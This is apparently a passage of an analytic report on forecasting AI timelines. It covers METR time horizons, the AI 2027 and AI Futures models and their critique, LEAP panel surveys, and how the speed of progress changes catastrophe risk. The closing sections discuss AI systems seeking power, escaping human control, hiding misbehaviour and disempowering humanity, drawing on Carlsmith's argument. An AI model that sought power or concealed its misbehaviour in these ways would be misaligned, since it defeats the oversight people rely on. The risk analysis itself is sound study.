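In the same calculation, even maintaining the doubled pace requires AI to add ever more research labor, because each improvement is harder to find than the last. Growth becomes superexponential only if better AI adds labor faster than ideas get harder to find and experiments run short. In informal polls, Anthropic staff estimated speedups as high as 12-fold. These polls are consistent with Cotra's figure, but METR gave them little weight because the respondents had hardly deliberated. METR also found that AI systems had not yet carried out major, high-impact model-training tasks on their own.

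Todd, whose forecasting record has been good, extended Anthropic's internal data on how much of its research AI carries out. According to a post that Mowshowitz quotes, if the trend continues, Claude will lead the company's research by mid-2027, and the research will plausibly be close to fully automated by the end of that year. A share of research cannot exceed 100%, so this measure has to follow some kind of S-curve. The last part of the work could take much longer to automate than the trend suggests if it consists of the tasks AI does worst.

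### Benchmarks and everyday work

That last part might be work that calls for judgment. AI did much worse on such tasks in METR's November update. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train models intensively wherever a program can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics, but a program can't quickly check whether a research direction is promising.

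*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark-based horizons with data that OpenAI and Google published about AI's performance on the companies' own work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons Naam derives from benchmark scores are 33 times as long as the horizon for work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one for work at Google. His benchmark figures are converted from Epoch Capabilities Index scores rather than measured directly by METR, so the conversion may explain part of the gap.

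A constant 33-fold gap equals about five doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, everyday work would follow the same curve as the benchmarks, only about a year and a half later. Naam's more important finding is that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend would predict. If that continues, the delay will grow every year. Four months of data from one company are too few to establish a separate curve for everyday work, but they give forecasters who define powerful AI by the jobs it can do a good reason not to rely on METR's line alone.

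## How the assumed curve moves forecasts of powerful AI

To get a date for powerful AI from a growth curve, a forecaster must also decide how far along the curve powerful AI lies. Both choices are easy to examine in the timelines model behind *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published in April 2025. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that replacing the model's accelerating curve with an exponential one moves the forecast from January 2027 to September 2028 when the other inputs are set to one author's best guesses. In the group's next model, the same change moves another author's forecast by five years.

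### From 15 minutes to a superhuman coder

The 2025 model forecasts the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The authors published almost no equations, so a pseudonymous computational physicist, titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, reconstructed them from the code. The simpler of the model's two methods extends METR's time horizon in five steps:

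1. Start with the 80% time horizon of the best AI of early 2025, which was 15 minutes.
2. Choose the time horizon at which an AI counts as a superhuman coder. Eli Lifland chose ten years, and his co-author Nikola Jurkovic chose a month and a half.
3. Choose a curve. The horizon first doubles in about 4.5 months and then keeps growing, either exponentially or superexponentially, with each doubling 10% shorter than the last. The authors gave each case a probability of 40–45% and left about 10% for slowing growth.
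4. Add a few months for the AI to become fast and cheap enough.
5. Shorten the wait to allow for AI systems speeding up AI research along the way.

A computer repeats the calculation many times, each time drawing most inputs at random from ranges the authors chose, and the spread of results becomes the forecast.

The third step can be worked out by hand. Counting a working year as 2,000 hours, Jurkovic's threshold is ten doublings above 15 minutes and Lifland's is a little over 16. Before any allowance for faster research, the waits are:

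| Curve | To 1.5 months | To 10 years | To an infinite horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months | never |
| Each doubling is 10% shorter | 29 months | 37 months | 45 months |

Switching from the exponential to the superexponential curve moves Jurkovic's forecast 16 months earlier and Lifland's three years earlier, because Lifland's threshold is further away. His higher threshold delays the forecast by 28 months on the exponential curve, but by only eight on the superexponential curve.

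The fifth step has an equally large effect. The authors estimated that AI was already making algorithmic research about 1.1 times as fast in 2025, and Lifland expected this factor to reach 8.5 by the time of the superhuman coder. The code averages the factor with a constant 1 for computing power, because AI was not speeding up the growth of computing power, so overall progress at the end runs almost five times as fast. With this speedup, Lifland's exponential case could arrive in September 2028, about three and a half years after the starting date instead of six. The "exponential" case therefore accelerates once research speedups are included.

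The starting horizon and a rough guide to the doubling time came from METR's measurements. The thresholds, the 10% shortening, the probability of each curve and the eventual research speedup were the authors' judgments.

### The case against the superexponential curve

titotal's main complaint was that the authors had given so much probability to one particular accelerating curve on such thin grounds. One of their arguments was that companies had begun to release models sooner after finishing them. But this suggests slower growth, not faster. If two models come out 12 months apart, and the older one waited seven months for release while the newer one waited one, developers finished them 18 months apart. Lifland agreed to remove the argument.

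Another argument was that long tasks differ from one another less than short ones do, so going from one-week to one-year tasks might be half as hard as going from one-hour to one-week tasks. titotal doubted this because AI systems learn from examples, and the internet has far more tutorials for short jobs than for long ones. The authors also cited the faster growth since 2024, but a single switch to a faster exponential would explain that just as well. Finally, they argued that an AI better than people at everything should have an infinite time horizon, though they weren't sure of this at the time.

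The curve also barely depends on where it starts. When a Reddit user replaced the initial 15 minutes with 15 nanoseconds, the most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds almost 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. But if each doubling is 10% shorter than the last, infinitely many fit into 45 months, so the wait for Lifland's ten-year threshold grows only from 37 months to just under 45.

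The write-up also didn't match the code. The authors' preferred method, called "benchmarks and gaps", begins with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up showed a logistic curve fitted to past scores, with a ceiling the authors had guessed. The code instead used dates that each forecaster had chosen. Lifland's 80% range ran from September 2025 to January 2031, while the fitted curve gave a range from early 2026 to early 2027. A widely shared graph of the *AI 2027* forecast didn't come from the model either, and its caption described doublings that got 15% easier, not 10%.

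titotal then drew six curves, each with a plausible story for why some data points should count more than others, and read off when each would cross the two thresholds:

| Story | Jurkovic's threshold (1.5 months) | Lifland's threshold (10 years) |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling is 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* superexponential curve with research speedups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
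| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Gradual acceleration without a date at which it becomes infinite | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Logistic curve with a ceiling of ten hours | never | never |

titotal endorsed none of them. The gradual acceleration is the most instructive, because it has the same number of adjustable parameters as the superexponential curve and fits METR's data equally well. Fitted to those data, the superexponential curve becomes infinite by 2030, when the gradual one has reached a few months.

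### What the authors accepted and what they defended

The authors had offered to pay critics who found errors, and they gave titotal $500. The most consequential error was in the research speedups. titotal ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI tools had slowed AI research in 2022 to about 0.6 times its speed without them. The code had filled in the values between 1.1 and 8.5 incorrectly. Halfway to the superhuman coder, it used the geometric mean of the two, about 3.1. Lifland had meant to take the geometric mean of only the parts above 1, which gives 1 + √(0.1 × 7.5), or about 1.9.

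Fixing this made the median date about nine months later. This fix, corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few of the authors' own corrections together moved the time-horizon method's median from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. Sarma and colleagues call for independent stress tests of influential timeline models, and this episode is a good reason for them, since two outsiders working from public code helped move a prominent forecast by more than two years.

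The authors replied to the 15-nanosecond test that nobody should lower the starting horizon without also changing the doubling time. If doublings get easier as AI becomes more capable, they must have been much harder at 15 nanoseconds. If the 10% rule is extended backwards, the first doubling from there would take about 16 years, and reaching 15 minutes would take about 160 years. This is a fair answer to the absurd result, but it also means that the starting horizon and the doubling time have to change together, whereas the simulation held one fixed and varied the other.

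They also defended the superexponential curve, and by late 2025 thought they should have given it more than 45%. Their main argument was now the one they had earlier hesitated over, that when task length is measured in human working time, an AI has an infinite horizon if it beats people at tasks of every length. Lifland illustrates this with a human coder sped up 100-fold. If an ordinary attempt at a task succeeds 2% of the time, and the coder can recognize success, then 100 attempts in the same period succeed at least once with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 87%, which exceeds the 80% threshold however long the task is.

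If such an AI arrives after a finite amount of progress, the horizon must at some point grow faster than any exponential. The argument doesn't establish when, and the authors concede that growth could stay nearly exponential until shortly before the AI arrives. Lifland guessed from his own coding experience that the acceleration would become substantial at horizons between weeks and months. METR's longest measured horizons didn't reach about one working week until November 2026, so the lack of clear acceleration before then is weak evidence against his guess.

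### The AI Futures Model

The group's successor model, released in December 2025, covers the path from today's AI to superintelligence. Its first milestone is the automated coder. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines this as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

The model measures progress in effective compute, the computing power a developer would need to train an equally good AI with the methods of a fixed reference year. Effective compute grows when companies buy more chips and when researchers find better algorithms. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute each doubling of the time horizon requires, and from that how much an automated coder requires. The model then simulates chips, researchers, experiments and AI assistance to estimate when developers will reach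 that amount.

A single parameter, d, sets the shape of the curve. If the next doubling of the horizon requires a 10-fold increase in effective compute, the one after it requires a further 10^d-fold increase, the one after that a 10^(d²)-fold increase, and so on. Successive doublings get easier if d is below 1, stay equally hard if it is 1, and get harder if it is above 1. Lifland's median for d was 0.92.

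Although 0.92 is close to 1, its effect compounds with each doubling. He put the horizon of an automated coder at roughly 130 years of work, about 19 doublings above half an hour. Together, these doublings require 19 times as many orders of magnitude of effective compute as the first one if d = 1, but only about ten times as many if d = 0.92. If a horizon of one month were enough, the two figures would be 8.4 and 6.3, so d matters most to forecasters who set a distant threshold. It affects dates even more, because the authors expect investment in chips and researchers to grow more slowly in later years, when developers would take longer to acquire whatever effective compute they still lack.

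The table shows how much the parameter changes the forecast date of the automated coder. The first three results use inputs from Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project. A reader who wrote to titotal about the model got the fourth from the model's public version.

| Difficulty of later doublings | Automated coder |
|---|---|
| Each easier than the last | 2029 |
| All equally hard | 2034 |
| All equally hard, with a current doubling time of about four months | 2030 |
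| All equally hard, in the reader's test | 2042 |

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gives dates from 2028 to 2049 when only this parameter varies. Its author, Thomas Kwa, thinks time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the parameter's value. In Kokotajlo's results, assuming no acceleration delays the forecast by five years, but a faster current pace brings it forward by four. A forecaster who is unsure of the curve's shape can therefore still learn a good deal by measuring its current slope.

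The new model produced later dates than the old one, even though it kept the superexponential curve. With Lifland's median inputs, the forecast for the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of the five years to a smaller boost from AI-assisted research. The boost is smaller partly because the old model had ignored the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Slower growth in computing power and staff accounts for another year, and the need for computing power to run experiments accounts for a fourth. The remaining year comes from revised inputs, mostly for the time horizon.

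The assumed curve matters again after coding is automated, when progress depends heavily on research taste, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them. In the old model, each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed took about 70% as long as the one before. In the new model's median case, each would take 20% longer than the one before if only research taste were improving. If the first doubling takes six months, five doublings take about 17 months under the old assumption and 45 under the new one. Lifland's simulations still give a 38% chance that the doublings get faster, and growth in computing power shortens the wait in every simulation.

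### Models with less distance to cover

By the first quarter of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. Later that year, the AI Futures Project added two ways of estimating when the automated coder will arrive that don't use time horizons. One extrapolates the revenue of the leading AI company. The other, which the authors prefer, extrapolates coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's software engineers.

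The uplift method can be checked by hand. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers were working twice as fast with AI (an uplift of 2), that the part of the uplift above 1 was doubling every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The part above 1 must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. If each doubling were 10% shorter than the last, it would take 18 months. The curve's shape therefore changes this forecast by three months, whereas it changes forecasts that extrapolate through 19 doublings of the time horizon by years.

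This robustness comes with a less certain starting point. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested that uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, but people may overestimate how much their tools help them. Kokotajlo treats 1.04, the low end of an estimate from a METR study, as roughly the lowest plausible value. With that starting value, the same calculation gives a time of almost four years.

All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo slightly more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the inputs for each method and fed them into the same underlying model. They tried not to look at the results while choosing, though Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before he set his inputs for the full one. The forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as technically feasible, so any deliberate slowdown would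 make the dates later.

Kwa's model is a more independent check, though he built it as a simplification of the AI Futures Model. It has eight parameters instead of 33 and uses neither time horizons nor superexponential growth. Kwa assumes that AI does a fraction f of the tasks in AI research, that people work only on the rest, and that their work limits the speed of research. The same human labor then gets 1/(1 − f) times as much research work done, which is twice as much when f is 50% and 100 times as much when f is 99%. As effective compute grows, f rises along a logistic curve, approaching but never reaching 100%.

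On such a curve, the odds f/(1 − f) grow exponentially if effective compute does. Suppose AI did 20% of research tasks at the start of 2025 and 37.5% a year later. The odds would have risen from 0.25 to 0.6, a factor of 2.4. If they kept growing by that factor each year, they would reach 99, which corresponds to 99% of tasks, in late 2031. Kwa's full simulation, which allows for changing inputs, gives a median of 2032.

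Kwa's results depend mainly on how quickly software improvements become harder to find and on how much more capable AI must be to automate the next share of tasks. A pessimistic value for the first gives 2034. Changing the second moves the median past 2036 only if going from 50% to 73% automation takes more than a 37-fold gain in efficiency. Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will put superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. A skeptic would mostly argue that one of those exceptions will happen, and the model can't show how likely a stall is. Kwa also can't test the model against the past, because AI automated very little research before 2025.

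### Earlier forecasts from computing power

Before forecasters had time horizons to extrapolate, they usually asked when computers would match the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AI would reach human level by 2010, and in 1999 he moved the date to 2040. Around 2000, the inventor Ray Kurzweil settled on 2029, and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gave 2028 as his median.

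Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated the computing power needed to train something like a brain, allowing for improving algorithms. Its median forecast was 2050. Tom Davidson's later model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and gave 2040. The AI Futures Project reports that updating Davidson's model with the faster growth in computing power and algorithmic progress since then moves the date to the late 2020s or early 2030s. GATE, a related model from Epoch AI that also covers the wider economy, gives 2034. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, a simpler extrapolation of investment, hardware and algorithms, gives a high chance of transformative AI by 2050.

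These models seldom need a superexponential curve for AI ability, but they are just as sensitive to growth rates. When analysts compared the inputs chosen by forecasters in the 2022 tournament with Epoch AI's, annual growth in spending explained more of the difference in dates than any other input, followed closely by the pace of algorithmic progress. The old brain-based forecasts from Kurzweil and Legg now look better than most of their contemporaries' expectations. But Moravec's first forecast used the same idea and missed by decades, so the method deserves only part of the credit.

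### LEAP's eighth wave

Most forecasters don't build models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the results of the LEAP panel's eighth wave, which ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026. It asked panel members about both the near future of METR's benchmark and artificial general intelligence (AGI).

| Question | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
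|---|---|---|---|
| Longest 80% time horizon by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours | 3.5 hours | 3 hours |
| Year in which the 80% time horizon reaches 8 hours | 2030 | 2028 | 2037 |

The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Reaching 3.4 hours by the end of the year takes 1.2 doublings in just over eight months, or about seven months per doubling. This is METR's old long-run pace, and growth had already been faster than that for two years. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes another 1.2 doublings, which the experts' median forecasts spread over three years or more. Their forecasts therefore imply that growth slows sharply after 2026.

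Individual experts need not have pictured such a curve. Suppose an expert gives a 45% chance that progress stalls before eight hours and expects the trend to continue otherwise. Her median is the year by which the total probability reaches 50%, which takes 91% of the 55% she gave to continued growth. She will name a late year even though she thinks an early one is most likely. A median date can therefore reflect the chance of a plateau more than the expected pace of progress.

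The panel defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of professionals on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of their labor. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If they do, the median year is 2050. Half of that 80% therefore falls by 2050, so the overall chance is about 40% by then and passes 50% only around 2057. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

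The panel's expectations rose only slightly over nine months of rapid progress. On a ten-level scale of technological importance, where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9, the experts' average forecast for AI in 2040 rose from 7.86 to 8.06. The superforecasters' average rose more, from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Which forecasts the data have supported

On May 8, before the LEAP survey had closed, METR estimated the 80% time horizon of Anthropic's Mythos model at three hours and six minutes. That was close to what the experts expected for the end of December.

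The same measurement tests the 2025 model. Starting from 15 minutes in April 2025, a constant doubling time of 4.5 months gives 1.6 hours a year later, and doubling times that shrink by 10% each time give 1.9 hours. Mythos exceeded both. METR's newer tasks raised GPT-5's result by 55%. If they raised Mythos's by as much, its result without them would still be two hours. The model's starting pace, which was much faster than METR's long-run trend, has therefore held up well.

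The full accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's inputs and the research speedups, overestimated progress. It predicted a horizon of a month and a half by mid-2026, but in November even the best models' 50% horizons were only about a working week. METR's long-run trend was too low. Cotra calculated that it implied a 50% horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026, about half of what models had reached by November.

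Of titotal's six curves, the exponential at the 2024–2025 pace has come closest. In December 2025, Kokotajlo doubted that this pace would last. He expected growth to slow towards the long-run average because companies could not keep expanding reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) as quickly as they had. Eleven months later, horizons were still doubling about every 3.6 months.

None of this establishes how long a time horizon an automated coder needs. Jurkovic's figure is a month and a half for the superhuman coder, and Lifland's is 130 years for the automated coder, which is ten doublings longer. Even if both accepted a constant doubling time of 3.6 months, their dates would differ by three years.

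## How the speed of progress changes the probability of catastrophe

Forecasters who move the arrival of powerful AI forward must still decide how much that changes the risk. In May and June 2026, members of the LEAP panel estimated the probability of an AI-caused global catastrophe under both slow and rapid AI progress until 2030. The median expert put the probability of a catastrophe by 2050 at 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress.

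### Slow and rapid progress

The Forecasting Research Institute describes a slow scenario, in which AI is merely a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* quotes the full text of the slow scenario from LEAP's first wave. In that scenario, by the end of 2030, AI can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student, but it rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems. Household robots can load a dishwasher, though more slowly than most people. The scenarios describe what AI can do reliably and at no more than the cost of a human professional, whether or not anyone uses it.

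These were the median expert's probabilities that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Deadline | Slow progress | No assumption about speed | Rapid progress | Rapid divided by slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% | 12.5 |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 5 |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 5 |

Optimists and pessimists agreed that faster progress is more dangerous because it leaves less time to adapt, but they disagreed about how bad things would get. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into imposing protections before any disaster could kill a tenth of humanity.

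The assumed speed of AI progress barely changed the experts' estimates of the risk from other causes. Assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 15% chance of a global catastrophe of any kind by 2100, which leaves about 5% for other causes. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed roughly 30% of the total risk to AI. If AI's 2% is 30% of the total, the total is 6.7%, which leaves just under 5% for other causes. Subtracting medians is imprecise, but the experts evidently didn't expect faster AI to prevent many other disasters, for example by speeding up the development of vaccines.

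Experts also expected speed to matter less for ordinary harm. The median expert expected the FBI to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses in 2031 if progress was slow and $70 billion if it was rapid, which is 52% more rather than five times as much.

### Combining the scenarios

A forecaster who doesn't know how fast AI will progress can combine her answers with the law of total probability. Let C be a catastrophe, R rapid progress and S slow progress, and let P(C | R) be the probability of a catastrophe if progress is rapid. If R and S are the only possibilities,

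P(C) = P(R) × P(C | R) + P(S) × P(C | S)

With the experts' figures for 2050 and a 25% chance of rapid progress, the risk is 0.25 × 5% + 0.75 × 1% = 2%. Each increase of ten percentage points in the chance of rapid progress adds 0.4 points to the risk. Someone who raised her probability of rapid progress from 25% to 50% after the AI results of 2026 would therefore raise her estimate of the risk from 2% to 3%. Even if she were certain of rapid progress, her estimate would be only 5%.

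The 2% matches the experts' answer when they made no assumption about speed, but this doesn't show that they gave rapid progress a 25% chance. The same calculation implies a 24% chance of rapid progress with the 2030 deadline and 38% with the 2100 deadline. A coherent person would use the same probability for every deadline, because it always refers to progress until 2030. The two-way split also leaves out LEAP's moderate scenario.

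The medians of a group's forecasts can violate the law of total probability even if each person's forecasts satisfy it. The three hypothetical forecasters below all give rapid progress a 25% chance and combine their answers correctly.

| Forecaster | Risk if progress is slow | Risk if progress is rapid | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Bob | 0% | 20% | 5% |
| Charlie | 3% | 5% | 3.5% |
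| Median | 1% | 5% | 3.5% |

Putting the medians of 1% and 5% into the formula gives 2%, but the median overall risk is 3.5%. The three medians don't all come from the same person, so the bottom row doesn't describe anyone's beliefs. An analyst can get a consistent group forecast by combining each person's answers before taking the median, or by using means throughout if everyone gives the scenarios the same probabilities.

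### Curves outside the scenarios

LEAP's scenarios describe how capable AI is in 2030, not the shape of the curve that leads there. If progress were superexponential and reached the rapid scenario in 2028, AI would be far beyond that scenario by 2030, and we can't infer from the experts' 5% what they would think of that world. One of the LEAP report's authors acknowledged in a reply to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* that the scenario question in the first wave wasn't designed for extreme possibilities.

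Even the slow scenario assumes a lot of progress, an objection raised in the post itself. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) includes a flatter OECD scenario in which progress stalls after 2025, because larger training runs bring diminishing returns or because computing power, investment or new ideas run short. In that scenario, AI in 2030 quickly does a range of tasks that take people hours, but it makes errors and needs a lot of human help.

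AI progress during 2026 has already ruled out a stall at the level of 2025 and overtaken parts of LEAP's slow scenario. That scenario describes AI that rarely finds new solutions to difficult problems, and such AI would not have solved the Navier–Stokes problem. For mental work, though not necessarily for robots and cars, the slow scenario would now require progress to nearly stop. A forecaster who gave that scenario most of her probability has good reason to move some of it towards the faster scenarios, and her risk estimate should rise accordingly.

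A pilot study by METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to accelerate threefold, meaning that before 2029, effective compute would grow as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Most of this disagreement disappeared when they assumed one observable result, that AI would outperform human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The medians were then 20.5% and 18%.

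Superforecasters and experts still disagreed about the danger when they assumed faster progress. The study asked about four extreme events, including COVID-level disasters and a halving or doubling of the world's energy use in one year. The superforecasters' median was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. Assuming a threefold or even tenfold acceleration raised both groups' forecasts by similar factors, so the ratio between them stayed about the same. The experts mostly took a threefold acceleration to imply artificial general intelligence, while the superforecasters expected physical obstacles and human intervention to limit its effects. The medians could easily shift with a different sample, since there were only 18 participants and some disagreed by several orders of magnitude, but the pattern resembles the one in the 2023 adversarial collaboration.

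The skeptics' median there was 0.12%, and the concerned group's was 20%, about 170 times as high. If the skeptics multiplied their estimate by five, the LEAP experts' factor, they would reach 0.6%, and the concerned group's figure would still be 33 times as high. Switching from slow to rapid progress therefore changes an estimate much less than switching from one forecaster to another can. AIRO's factor of 1.42 is smaller than LEAP's, but it reflects only a modest surprise in benchmark scores over six months. LEAP's factor, like AIRO's, doesn't measure the effect of slowing AI down, because LEAP's slow world may also have stricter regulation that makes AI safer.

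### More years at risk

Faster progress can raise the probability of a catastrophe by a given date in two ways. Powerful AI arrives earlier, so the world is exposed to it for more years before that date. There is also less time to prepare, which can make each of those years more dangerous.

The effect of exposure is easy to calculate if the yearly risk h is constant once powerful AI exists. If it arrives in year a, the probability of a catastrophe by year T is

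1 − (1 − h)^(T − a)

The table uses a hypothetical yearly risk of 0.2% and ignores catastrophes that don't require powerful AI.

| Powerful AI arrives | Risk by 2040 | Risk by 2050 | Risk by 2100 | Risk by 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2% | 4% | 13% | 29% |
| 2040 | 0% | 2% | 11% | 27% |
| 2060 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 24% |

A 30-year delay removes all of the risk by 2040 but less than half of the risk by 2100, so estimates for near deadlines are much more sensitive to the assumed growth curve. In the AI Futures Model, making every doubling of the time horizon equally hard moved Kokotajlo's forecast for the automated coder from 2029 to 2034. If catastrophe becomes possible in the year of that milestone, the five-year delay cuts the risk by 2040 from 2.2% to 1.2%, but the risk by 2100 only from 13.3% to 12.4%. A disagreement of this size about the curve has little effect on the estimate for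 2100, at least through the number of years of exposure.

The LEAP experts' forecasts don't fit the assumption of a constant yearly risk well. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert in the eighth wave gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100, with a quarter of that chance falling by 2039, half by 2050 and three-quarters by 2065. Placing each quarter of the probability at the middle of its period and applying a yearly risk of 0.2% gives a total risk of about 0.9% by 2050 and 7% by 2100. About an eighth of the century's risk would then come before 2050, compared with two-fifths in the experts' own forecasts of 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100.

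A risk concentrated soon after AGI arrives fits their figures better. Suppose AGI's arrival brings a one-off risk of 5% and almost none afterwards. The chance of arrival is about 40% by 2050 and 80% by 2100, so the risk is 2% by 2050 and 4% by 2100. In that case, bringing AGI forward from 2060 to 2040 doesn't change the total risk by 2100. The experts may also have been thinking of catastrophes from AI that falls short of AGI, which would raise the early figures.

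### Less time to prepare

Exposure alone can't easily explain the fivefold difference between LEAP's scenarios. If the scenarios differed only in how early advanced AI arrived, the slow scenario would gradually catch up and the ratio would shrink as the deadline moved from 2050 to 2100, but the ratio stayed at five.

Suppose powerful AI arrives in 2030 in the rapid world and in 2060 in the slow one. By 2100, the rapid world has been exposed to the risk for 70 years and the slow one for 40. To reach the experts' 10% and 2%, the yearly risk must be about 0.15% in the rapid world and 0.05% in the slow one. Under these assumptions, earlier arrival accounts for a factor of 1.75 and greater danger per year for a factor of three. For exposure alone to explain the difference, powerful AI would have to arrive around 2087 in the slow world. It would then pose no risk by 2050, but the experts put the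 risk by that year at 1%.

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, gives several reasons why faster progress could make AI more dangerous. People have less time to learn from early failures and correct them, and society goes through more upheaval at once. The same lead over rivals also gives a bigger advantage to a developer, or to an AI system that people have lost control of. For example, a three-month lead is worth less than one doubling of capability if each doubling takes 3.6 months, but three doublings, or a factor of eight, if each takes one month.

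The faster AI capabilities grow just before systems can cause a catastrophe, the less time people have to learn from warning signs. Suppose that AI systems first show clear signs of seeking power four doublings before they could cause a catastrophe, that the risk would be 8% with no preparation, and that each year of work after the warning halves it.

| Time per doubling after the warning | Time to prepare | Remaining risk |
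|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 28 months | 1.6% |
| 3.6 months | 14 months | 3.5% |
| 1 month | 4 months | 6.3% |

All three curves could reach the dangerous level on the same day. An exponential curve would get there by doubling at regular intervals, while a superexponential one could start lower and go through the last four doublings quickly. A forecast date for powerful AI therefore isn't enough to determine the risk, because two people who agree on the date can disagree about how much warning there will be.

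The table assumes that safety work proceeds at a fixed pace per year. Carlsmith points out that AI could itself help people detect and contain dangerous systems. If AI sped up safety work exactly as much as it sped up everything else, the same amount of safety work would get done during each doubling, however long the doubling took, and the three rows would show the same risk. Some of the work, such as passing laws and negotiating international agreements, probably can't speed up that much.

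Slower progress gives people more time, but they may not use it well. Scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896, and a consensus on climate change began to form in the 1980s, yet emissions remain a problem. AI systems may also become better at hiding misbehavior as they improve, so warnings could become rarer even if the danger remains. A slower pace also lets more companies and countries catch up, which raises the chance that at least one of them is careless. These are good reasons to doubt that halving the speed would halve the risk, but they don't suggest that it would increase the risk overall.

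### Carlsmith's chain of conditions

Carlsmith's report also shows where the speed of progress enters an estimate built from separate premises. He considers AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand what they could gain by having power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or political strategy. His argument has six premises about the period up to 2070, each of which assumes that the earlier ones hold.

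| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use do seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% |
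| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six gives 5.1%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10% without publishing new values for the premises.

Modest changes in the inputs can produce such a revision. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a fifth (from 65% to 78%, for example) multiplies the result by 1.2⁵, or about 2.5, and gives 12.8%. Lowering them by a fifth gives 1.7%. If errors of this size were independent, they would partly cancel, and the result would typically be off by a factor of about 1.5. But someone who is generally too optimistic about AI is likely to be wrong in the same direction on several premises. When Carlsmith tried low and high values throughout, he got results from about 1% to about 40%.

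The number of steps can also bias the answer. People hesitate to give any premise a probability near 100%, so adding premises tends to lower the product. They also struggle to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true. Someone who has accepted that AI systems have already done $1 trillion in damage by seeking power should be much more worried about the next step than she is today, but she may answer as if little had happened. As a check, Carlsmith rewrote the argument with three premises and got 65% × 35% × 20%, again about 5%. This agreement is only weak evidence against bias, because he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises and deliberately kept his answers consistent. The product is also a lower bound, since power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if one of the premises were false.

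The date of powerful AI directly affects only the first premise. A reader who is certain that such systems will be possible by 2070 can replace 65% with 100%, which raises the result from 5.1% to 7.9%. A steeper growth curve can't raise it above 7.9% just by bringing the date forward.

Larger changes have to come from the later premises. Carlsmith gave the third premise only 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to work on controlling the goals of AI systems. He gave the fourth 65% partly because he expected people to respond to early warnings, and the fifth 40% because people might still contain the damage, especially if progress was gradual. All three reasons weaken if progress is fast. Raising these probabilities to 50%, 75% and 55%, and keeping the first premise at 100%, gives an overall estimate of 15.7%. The new values are hypothetical, but an earlier date alone raises the original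 estimate by about half, and moderate pessimism about preparation can then double it.

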